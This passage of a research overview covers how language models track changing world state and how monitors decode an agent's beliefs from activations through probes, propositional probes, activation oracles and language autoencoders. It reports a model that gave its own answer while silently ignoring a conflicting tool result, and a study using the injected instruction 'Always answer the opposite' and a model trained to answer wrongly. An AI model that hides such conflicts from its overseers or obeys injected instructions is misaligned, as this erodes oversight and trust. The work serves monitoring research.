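Nobody yet knows how the successful models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models may compress each subject and verb into one vector, use separate slots on the same word, or move one binding to the next token. The test requires an immediate answer. A model that can reason in writing first may avoid the problem by restating the text as four simple sentences. An agent could encounter the same structure in a note such as "the nightly job writes and the cleanup job deletes customers.bak".

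### Are these object files?

Like object files, binding IDs tie features together through an index separate from the features, and both can produce swap errors.

The current-entity and prior-entity slots are less like object files, because they depend on position in the text. When the description of Bob begins, Alice moves from the current-entity slot to the prior-entity slot. When Carol's begins, Bob takes Alice's place and the record of Alice fades. An object file would stay with Alice no matter how many people were described after her. The slots also differ from those in working memory, because each is a different way of encoding a trait. Bogdan and Lindsey used four because more added little accuracy, so the number is unrelated to the human limit of about four items.

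An ordering ID is more stable, since the first entity remains first as the text grows, but it doesn't track changes to an entity either. Once the model has processed "Alice is tall", its activations for those words are fixed, and a later sentence about Alice can only add new activations at later positions. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models do not update a world state step by step as changes occur.

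### Where a monitor should read

Suppose an agent's context lists a disposable test database and a live one on the next line. A probe at the second line may correctly decode that the previous database is disposable. If the agent then tries to erase the test database but retrieves the live address by mistake, the decoded state still looks right because the model never used that copy of the fact. A probe that doesn't distinguish the slots for the current and previous entities could also attach "disposable" to the live database.

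An accurate copy that the model doesn't use can still reveal a contradiction between the state and the action, but it is poor evidence of what the model based the action on.

The problem extends beyond neighbouring entities. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features and studied a probe for whether statements are true. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that were in both groups flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that were only in the probe's group flipped about 6%.

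In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found a similar gap in eight models that had to identify relations between shapes, such as whether two lines are parallel. On a scale from 0 to 1, linear probes scored about 0.7, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Part of this gap may come from the unfamiliar answer format, since training on only 400 examples substantially improved the answers of the three models they trained.

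Before relying on a probe, developers can therefore patch the activations it reads and check whether the agent's next action changes. They also need to choose the layer carefully. In the story about Carla, the last token encodes "second drink" until about layer 52 and "coffee" only after that. A probe trained to identify the drink at layer 40 might do well if coffee usually came second in the training stories, but fail on stories where coffee came first.

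## Whether models keep a running state or rebuild it when asked

By step 31, the migration agent's context contains two lines about the backup, one from when the agent made it and one from when the agent deleted it. The model might keep a running state, updating a record of every file as it reads each command, so that its activations encode "no backup" before anything depends on it. A monitor could then read the whole world state at any token. Or the model might combine the two lines only when later text makes the backup relevant, in which case there may be nothing about the backup for a monitor to read until then.

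### Seven boxes

Tang and colleagues tested these hypotheses with a task that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, with objects drawn from a set of 100. It then lists up to twelve operations. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes one out, and MOVE transfers one to another box. The prompt ends with words such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents. Nothing before this final phrase indicates which box the model will have to describe.

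If the model keeps a running state, its activations at the final "the" should encode the contents of every box. Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on these activations. Global probes predicted which box each object was in, if any. Local probes predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, and mention probes predicted whether the text had mentioned the object. The researchers scored the global and local probes only on mentioned objects, because most of the 100 objects never appear and a probe could otherwise do well by always answering "not present".

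In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy in every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The mention probes also did well, so the model represents which objects have been mentioned but doesn't sort them by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The 90% figure overstates the local probes' performance, since most mentioned objects are not in the queried box. The local probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were there.

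A model that keeps a running state might also store it elsewhere in the text, for example by recording a box's new contents at the box number in each operation. Probes at those positions detected only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of their predicted objects were correct. Probing the full stop after the last operation also worked less well than probing the final "the".

The model might instead process the operations one at a time across successive layers at the final token. If so, probes should find a box's earlier contents in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order, even on prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model seems to collect the relevant operations in parallel.

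Linear probes can miss a state that the model encodes in a more complicated way. CodeLlama-13B is also poor at the task, giving the exact contents of non-empty boxes less than 30% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B is better, but both models are more than two years old, and newer ones may work differently.

### Adding and removing

To see how the models answer without a running state, Tang and colleagues traced which attention heads, the separate attention units within each layer, produce the answer. The models handle PUT with much the same lookback they use for descriptions in which nothing changes. After "Put the watch into Box 1", the model stores the watch's position in the order of objects at the box number. When asked about Box 1, it retrieves that position and uses it to find the word "watch". PUT leaves the original entry for Box 1 unchanged and adds another, so the model has to retrieve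 both to answer correctly. CodeLlama-13B usually named either the original objects or the added ones, and rarely both.

REMOVE is harder to explain, because the model must leave something out. Tang and colleagues found that a removal lowers the removed object's rank among the possible answers, even when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the query. Using probes, they found a "removed" tag at two places in the removal sentence: the object's name and the box number. Erasing the tag at the object's name brought the object back into the model's answers, while erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object.

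In "Remove the jar from Box 2", "jar" comes before the box number, so the tag at "jar" cannot depend on that number. The model marks the jar as removed from every box. This shortcut works in the original task because no object appears in more than one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer repaired those failures.

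| Situation | Wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

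The repair works less well for the peach because the model also has to work out that PUT came after REMOVE.

An agent could face the second situation when two servers each have an account called "admin". If it deletes the account on the test server, a model with this shortcut might treat the live server's account as gone too and skip the step that locks it. A probe at the server's name could correctly decode that only the test server's account was deleted, but the model's answer would depend on the cruder tag at "admin".

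### Swapping contents

In Tang and colleagues' task, every operation names the object it affects, which may make a running state unnecessary. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps, which name only the boxes. Their prompts describe a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then a swap of the contents of R and S. The model must then say what Box R contains. A model with a running state would record at the swap that R now contains the sock.

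Oh and Demberg patched activations at different positions in four Gemma and Llama models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, without passing through an updated record of Box R. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. The model seems to leave the original pairs unchanged and, when asked about R, use the swap to look up what S contained at the start. The result was the same with more boxes and a second, irrelevant swap.

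In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The model can therefore put off the update even when not every operation names the full set of objects and boxes, although one or two swaps are still easy to resolve at the end.

### Models trained to report every state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, provide the best evidence for a running state. They trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to output the current order after each one. Probes could read that order from the later layers at each position, as we would expect if the models keep a running state.

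The models did not get there by updating the previous state, however. Li and colleagues looked for signs of step-by-step simulation and found none. Many models instead combined the rearrangements in blocks. Two consecutive rearrangements have the same effect as a single one, so a model can combine neighbouring pairs in one layer, groups of four in the next, and so on. Let $c_0(t)$ be the single rearrangement at step $t$, and $c_l(t)$ the combined one that the model stores there after layer $l$. Each layer then joins two blocks from the layer below:

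$$c_l(t) = c_{l-1}\big(t - 2^{l-1}\big) \ \text{followed by} \ c_{l-1}(t)$$

At layer 3, for example, each position stores the combined effect of the last eight rearrangements. Seven layers can cover 128 rearrangements, enough for a sequence of 100. This method is called an associative scan. Other models first worked out whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar scan to find the right one. Both kinds were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and much less accurate beyond it, but the models that used only the scan usually did better on longer sequences.

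Li and colleagues patched activations to check that the models used these intermediate results. The deeper the layer, the longer the stretch at the start of the sequence that no longer affected the output, because the models had already combined its information into later positions.

### Why depth limits sequential updating

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. The result from the top layer at one token cannot enter the bottom layer at the next. A model that updates its state one action at a time therefore needs at least one more layer for each action. An 80-layer model would run out of layers after about 80 actions.

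An associative scan needs far fewer layers, but the number still grows with the length of the text. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey proven results about such limits. They compare a transformer to a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Such circuits can solve the problems in a class called TC⁰. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If the two classes differ, as computer scientists conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects this way for sequences of every length without writing down intermediate steps. Tracking three objects doesn't run into this limit.

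For sequences of limited length, the outlook is better. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that for any task with a finite number of possible states, some transformer with $d$ layers can track the state over $n$ inputs as long as

$$n \le 2^{(d-9)/4}$$

This guarantees about 53 inputs for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80 layers. The result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

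Written reasoning eases the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a result from the top layer can re-enter at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to track any finite state, but a number that grows only logarithmically adds little power. These results, too, are about what a model could do with the right weights.

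For an agent, a written step can be a note such as "customers.bak deleted, no backup left". If the note is correct, the model can look up the state instead of working it out. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning also helps because the removal tag at the box number weakens as more operations follow, and writing out the steps shortens the distance over which the tag has to last.

### Why the findings differ

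The permutation models had to report the full order after every action, so they always needed the current state. In the box task, a pretrained model needs the contents of only one box, and only once. Training on ordinary text may do little to reward working out the contents of the other six boxes. The swap experiment is consistent with this explanation, since those models delayed the update even though the swap named no objects.

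The tasks also differ in how much computation they need. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into four levels, which it illustrates with changes to variables in a program:

1. A variable gets a value that never changes.
2. A later command replaces the value with a new one, such as x = 2.
3. The new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5.
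4. Variables exchange values, so x gets whatever y had.

At level 2, only the last assignment to a variable matters, and a model can find it without tracking what came before. Similarly, when a named object is moved into a named box, only its latest move matters. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found attention heads in GPT-2 XL that attend from the end of the prompt to the box named in that move. At levels 3 and 4, the last line of a long series of changes isn't enough to determine the final state. The permutation task is at level 4.

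The same paper tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on StateBench, a benchmark built around the four levels. The models did well at levels 1 and 2, but at levels 3 and 4 they fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. More training on these tasks may not fix this in transformers. When the researchers trained small models on level 4 sequences of up to 256 changes, the transformers did not master even those lengths. Models that carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next did, though they made errors on much longer sequences.

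Most of the migration agent's commands resemble level 2, because deleting a named file sets its status regardless of what happened before. Backup rotation is closer to level 4. A nightly script might move backup.2 to backup.3, then backup.1 to backup.2, then write a new backup.1. After a week of rotations and a few manual swaps, the agent can't tell which day's data is in backup.2 by finding the last line that mentions backup.2.

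### State that nobody writes down

In all of these tasks, the model can still look back at the text that determines the state. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* that the N-back test is a weak test of memory for the same reason, since the earlier letters remain in the model's context. They designed tests in which the information to be remembered appears nowhere in the text.

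In one test, researchers asked models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and included a ready-made reply saying that the model had done so. They then asked separately about each number, 200 times each. If a model had settled on a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1. Seven of the 17 models never said yes to any number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but this was probably luck, because its sum was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.005 with forty. The ready-made reply weakens the test, since the models never had a turn in which to choose a number themselves.

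In another test, the model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials. It still contradicted itself in 158 trials when every question named the object it was supposed to be imagining. Most of the contradictions could therefore come from errors in comparing objects or keeping answers consistent, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4o had no object in mind.

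In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) had models host a game of Hangman. The model gets a turn to choose a secret word, then reveals the positions of letters that a player guesses correctly. Partway through, the researchers copy the conversation several times. In one copy they ask for the word, and in the others they ask whether it is another word that fits the letters so far. A model with a fixed secret should confirm only the word it revealed. Standard chat models failed this test regardless of size, as did systems that retrieve facts from earlier in the conversation. Giving the model a private record that persists between turns restored consistency.

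The interface causes part of the failure. In the chat interfaces that Baldelli and colleagues described in January 2026, a reasoning model may choose "planet" in its hidden reasoning, but the interface discards that reasoning before the next turn, so the model then sees only the public conversation. They also prove that such a model can't both keep a secret and stay consistent. Suppose the visible letters fit both "planet" and "planes", and the player guesses T. The right reply depends on the secret, but the model's input is the same in both cases, so it can't give the right reply in both. The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret, so it doesn't cover a model that always derives the same word from the same opening message.

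An agent's world state differs from a secret word because the agent's context usually contains evidence about files and servers. But an agent also draws conclusions. At step 6, it may reason that an address belongs to the live database. If the harness discards that reasoning and the agent never wrote the conclusion down, the model has to work it out again at step 31 and may get a different answer.

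### Models and people

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared models with people on short stories in which characters move objects around. Forty-eight people had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer a question about where an object ended up. Their accuracy fell from 87.2% with one object in one place to 65.0% with three objects moving among three places when they had to produce the location themselves, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose from given answers. These figures exclude people who scored below 50% on a task.

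Stories with more to track were also longer, so Drożdż and Heilbron varied where in the story the relevant object appeared. How recently people had read about the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to have come from the number of objects and places.

Smaller models also did worse on more complex stories, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level of complexity. In Pythia, a family of older open models, scores rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million.

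The large models did no worse as complexity increased, as one would expect if they looked up the object's last move instead of holding the whole scene in memory, but this doesn't prove that they work this way. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people answered from memory after reading while the models still had the story in their context. Someone monitoring a model therefore can't conclude from high accuracy on such stories that it represents where everything is at any given moment.

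### Asking the question

At step 31, the command to drop the old table doesn't mention the backup. If the model gathers facts only when the text calls for them, its activations just before the command may encode the table's name but nothing usable about the backup. A probe for "the backup exists" would still output a probability, as it does for any input, and the monitor could wrongly treat it as the agent's belief.

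The monitor can get around this by querying the model on a copy of the agent's context. It adds an unfinished sentence to the copy, such as "The file backups/customers.bak is currently", and runs the model on it. It then reads the activations at the last word or uses the model's completion of the sentence, much as Baldelli and colleagues questioned copies of a Hangman game. The added sentence never enters the agent's own context. This can add little computation, since the provider can reuse its computation for the shared context and only has to process the added words.

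To do this, the monitor must identify the facts the command depends on. It should also give full paths and server names, because a model that marks removals globally may confuse two files with the same name. Even then, the model could give a wrong answer about the file that was not removed, as it did about the second pill.

The copy's answer shows what the model can work out when asked, which may differ from what the agent considered when it chose the command. If the copy answers "deleted" and the agent is about to drop the table anyway, the monitor has good reason to stop it, whether the agent ignored the fact or never looked it up. If the copy answers "available", it may be making the same mistake as the agent, so the monitor still needs to check the disk.

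## Methods for decoding a world state from activations

A developer can estimate what an agent's model represents about the world by questioning a copy of the agent or by reading the model's activations directly. The methods that read activations differ in what the developer has to train, what they output, and what kinds of mistakes to expect.

### Beakers, board games and grids

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) showed that a linear probe on a language model's activations can recover a changing state described in text. In Alchemy, one of their two tasks, a text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They wrote each possible claim about a beaker, such as that the second beaker has two units of red, as an English sentence and ran it through the model to get a vector. They also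 averaged the model's activations over the words that first described the beaker. A trained linear map turned this average into another vector, and the decoded state was the claim whose vector matched it best.

The probe correctly decoded the exact contents of 75.5% of beakers from the activations of the language model T5. Assuming that no beaker's contents had changed since the start was right for 62.7%, so the gain is modest. The probe got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of texts, which the simple assumption never did.

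T5 processes text in both directions, so its activations at the first mention of a beaker can reflect instructions that come later. The models that run today's agents attend only to earlier text, so a probe has to read activations at a position after those instructions. At such positions, Tang and colleagues found little information about any box except the queried one.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and decoded the contents of the squares from its activations, although the model had never seen a board. Small neural network probes worked much better than linear ones. A year later, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A fact can therefore seem to be missing from a model because researchers have described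 it in different terms from the model's. Another 2023 study used BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and reconstructed later layouts reasonably well from the activations of a transformer that received only the starting layout, the instruction and the actions.

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argue that the Othello result is ambiguous because the legal moves reveal most of the board, so a model that has learned only which moves are legal would encode the board anyway. To distinguish these possibilities, they had models plan how to carry objects between containers until everything was in its target place, and probed for three levels of detail. The finest level is enough to predict the result of any action. A coarser level merges states if each action has the same long-term value in all of them, and the coarsest records only the best action.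 Models that did the task reasonably well tended to keep the coarser, goal-related information and drop the details needed to predict future states.

This is a problem for a monitor meant to detect facts the agent has no use for. If the migration agent treats finishing the migration as its goal, whether a backup exists may not affect what it does, and its activations may not encode that fact.

### Fourteen facts at once

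If a probe decodes each of $n$ facts correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it decodes all $n$ correctly with probability $p^n$. For Li, Nye and Andreas's seven beakers, this gives $0.755^7 \approx 0.14$, close to the 14.3% they measured.

Suppose a monitor tracks seven database tables and decodes two facts about each: whether the agent has copied it and whether it has a backup. With 95% accuracy on each of these fourteen facts,

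$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$$

so the full decoded state is correct only 49% of the time. To get it right 95% of the time, the probe would need an accuracy of 99.6% on each fact.

Errors in the decoded facts are rarely independent. The full state would be right 95% of the time if errors always occurred together, but only 30% of the time if no two ever did. A monitor can avoid most of this problem by decoding only the facts that the next command depends on. If there are two such facts and their errors are independent, both will be right 90% of the time.

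### Propositional probes

Training a separate probe for every possible fact soon becomes impractical, because just 50 names and 50 countries give 2,500 statements about who lives where. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead decode individual words and then work out which belong together. This produces a list of logical statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

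The first step uses one probe for each category: names, countries, occupations and foods. To get a vector $u_i$ for "nurse", the researchers average the activations that represent "nurse" over many simple texts and subtract the average for all occupations. For a new token with activations $Z$, the probe outputs

$$P(Z) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i \; u_i \cdot Z & \text{if } \max_i \; u_i \cdot Z > h \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

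That is, it picks the best-matching occupation, or none if no match exceeds the threshold $h$.

The second step measures how strongly two tokens are bound, using the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt had discovered. The researchers start with a text in which Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, and move both pairs' labels to their midpoint. The model can no longer tell who lives where and gives the right country a probability of about 50%. They then consider shifting the activations for the names by $x$ and those for the countries by $y$, in opposite directions for the two people. If $F(x, y)$ is the resulting probability of the right country, the matrix of second derivatives

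$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F$$

identifies the pairs of shifts that restore the binding. Only 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions are needed. When the researchers exchanged two names' activations in these dimensions alone, the model's answers exchanged the countries too.

With $U$ for these 50 directions and $S$ for their strengths, the binding score of two tokens is

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

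In the last step, the method assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest score. If "nurse" scores higher with "Greg" than with "Laura", the result is WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The category determines the relation, so an occupation always goes with WorksAs.

Feng and colleagues tested this on Tulu-2-13B with texts that give three facts about each of two people. They fitted the word probes on template sentences and tested them on new templates, short stories and Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each person and allowed only answers from the right category. They then repeated both tests with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the text. The table shows how often each method got all six facts right.

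| Text | Asking | Probes | Asking, with the instruction | Probes, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

Most of the individual statements the probes decoded about the stories were still right. Part of the loss came from the first step, where the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts.

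Feng and colleagues present the added instruction as a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the model's input, but the wrong answers are unsurprising because the model was following its prompt. For a stronger test, they trained a copy of the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. When asked, this copy produced no correct statements. The probes got all six facts right in only 9% of texts, but their statements still scored 0.68 for overlap with the truth, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.78 before the training.

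In a third test, the texts stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Stereotypes distorted the model's answers and, to a lesser extent, the probes' readings. Some of the bias therefore seems to affect the binding itself, so a probe that reads the binding reproduces the error.

An agent's context would be harder to decode. With three people in the text, the binding score no longer clearly separated the second from the third. The tests also didn't include facts that change over time. The method attaches every value it finds to some entity, so a log in which an agent creates customers.bak and later deletes it could yield both Exists(customers.bak) and Deleted(customers.bak), with no indication of which is current. Because a value's category determines its relation to the entity, the method also couldn't distinguish a file's source server from its destination server.

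### Asking a copy of the model

Querying a copy of the agent needs no training. The monitor can add a closed question, such as "Does backups/customers.bak exist or not?", instead of an unfinished sentence, and compare the model's scores for the permitted answers. Reading the scores is better than letting the model write freely because the scores show how close the decision was.

Models may favour whichever option comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) offsets a bias of this kind, in questions to a trained decoder, by asking with the options in both orders and averaging. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the score for "exists" minus the score for "deleted" in the two orders, the probability of "exists" is

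$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m_1 + m_2}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $m_1 = 1.2$ and $m_2 = -0.4$. The first order alone gives 77%, a fairly clear "exists", while the second gives 40%, which favors "does not exist". Averaging $m_1$ and $m_2$ gives 60%, which is too uncertain to act on without checking the disk.

Feng and colleagues' stories show that asking can be far more accurate than probing when the model is trying to answer correctly. Asking is the better starting point for an agent that has simply lost track of a file. It fails when something distorts the answers, because the copy shares the agent's training and context, including any hostile instruction. Developers can also train a model to make its state easier to query. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) added descriptions of the true state to the training data for Alchemy, after which a text prompt was enough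 to retrieve the state.

### Decoders that answer in plain language

A linear probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, which trains a second language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes both the prompt that produces the activations and the question-answer pair. The correct answer is based on the prompt's contents because nobody can look up what the activations represent.

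Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on about a million examples. An oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, for example whether a sentence is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation vector $v_i$ from the target model to the oracle's own activations $h_i$ at a placeholder:

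$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the existing one. The training tasks include answering questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours on one high-end GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

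The oracles can answer questions unlike those in their training. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained an oracle the same way and reported 84% to 92.5% accuracy on three kinds of classification that were not in its training, where guessing gives 50%.

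Results are much worse on harder questions. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, judged about half of 77 answers too vague to be useful. In one test, a model worked on maths problems that either gave all the necessary information or left some out. The researchers picked 54 phrases that could occur in either case, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations at those words. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. A state monitor would need to detect this kind of difference, because a command to drop a table reads the same whether or not a backup exists.

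One possible explanation is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and then answers as any reader of that text would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared LatentQA decoders with ordinary models that saw only the text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, both scored 64% on average with Llama 3.1. With Ministral, the text-only model scored 68% and the decoder 61%. When the decoder had knowledge that the target model lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer.

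*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes oracles that are less vague and make things up less often. The improvement came mainly from training them on questions that are about how a model's reasoning will continue and are hard to answer from the preceding text. The paper also found that some apparent failures came from the threshold used to choose an answer. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. For open questions, the researchers sampled ten answers and kept one only if at least eight agreed. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer. Training the oracle further on specific tasks didn't beat simple linear probes, so there is little reason to use an oracle for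 monitoring when the questions are known in advance.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for questions and answers in the main training. One model, the verbalizer $V$, describes an activation vector $h$ in words, and another, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training minimizes the error

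$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

In a test resembling an agent's work, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then relied on that answer. A separate analysis of the features that influenced the model's answer supported this.

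The descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported details became more common during training, and that a different training signal slowed the increase.

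A state monitor depends on specific details because it must distinguish close alternatives, such as "the backup exists" and "the agent deleted the backup." Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one system's reconstructor to check which of several descriptions best fitted an activation vector. The right description beat descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent description with one false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing given that there were 35 comparisons. Training rewards a description for resembling its own target, but never for excluding a close alternative.

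### Checking what a decoder has learned

High accuracy on new examples can mislead if they closely resemble the training examples. Okcu and colleagues tested their grid-world probes on environment states held out from training. For the migration monitor, the test should use entire jobs with unfamiliar file names, because a probe could otherwise learn that agents usually delete customers.bak. Held-out tasks are a harder test, because the same fact may appear in a different kind of work.

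Control labels test whether a probe could learn almost any labels from the data. Researchers shuffle the true labels among the examples, as in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), and train the probe again. If it still scores well, its success on the true labels means little. Li, Nye and Andreas used a related control, decoding one object's state from the words for another. In Alchemy, accuracy fell almost to 32.4%, the score for always guessing the most common contents. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, it fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so information about an object was also present outside the words that named it.

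A text-only baseline tests how well another model can infer the world state from the transcript alone. If it does as well as the decoder, a developer can use that model as the monitor and skip the decoding. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends also running the oracle without activations, which exposes answers that come from the oracle's own knowledge. The most informative test cases are those in which the agent's model gets the state wrong, because a decoder that merely reconstructs the text may still report the true state, while one that reads the model's representation should reproduce the mistake.

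Researchers can also draw stronger conclusions about what a language model learned if they know exactly how its training text was generated. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses a grid world with a fully specified causal structure for this reason.

These checks test what information the activations contain, but researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses that information. Li, Nye and Andreas took two Alchemy texts with the same starting contents, one that empties the first beaker and one that empties the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. If the model uses the information in those activations, it should then treat both beakers as empty and stop suggesting pouring from either. With T5, 75.4% of suggestions were consistent with two empty beakers after the edit, compared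 with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts.

Plain-language descriptions of activations allow a similar edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the description of its activations to mention a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts.

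### Why a decodable fact may go unused

Fitting a probe uses the activations and the true answers, but not the model's next action. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both encode whether the backup exists, and later layers use only $h_2$ to choose a command. In the training runs the two always agree, so a probe may put all its weight on $h_1$ and score perfectly. If an unusual log entry changes $h_2$ but not $h_1$, the probe will correctly classify the backup as gone while the agent acts as if it still exists.

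A model's activations can also contain information that its output doesn't reflect. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), linear probes predicted whether a model would fail a task without a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. The signal was strong even when a model couldn't express the need for a tool in its output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences of symbols generated by random processes with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the probabilities of those states from the activations, but the model's own predictions were closer to those of a simpler process that ignores much of the earlier sequence.

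## Capacity and interference in language models

An agent can name the wrong location for a file while the right one is still in its context. Language models make more of these mistakes as the number of similar items grows. Either the model fails to find the right item, or it finds the item but other items distort its answer. A monitor has a better chance of catching the error in the second case, because the activations may contain the correct information even when the answer is wrong.

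### How many pairs a model can recall

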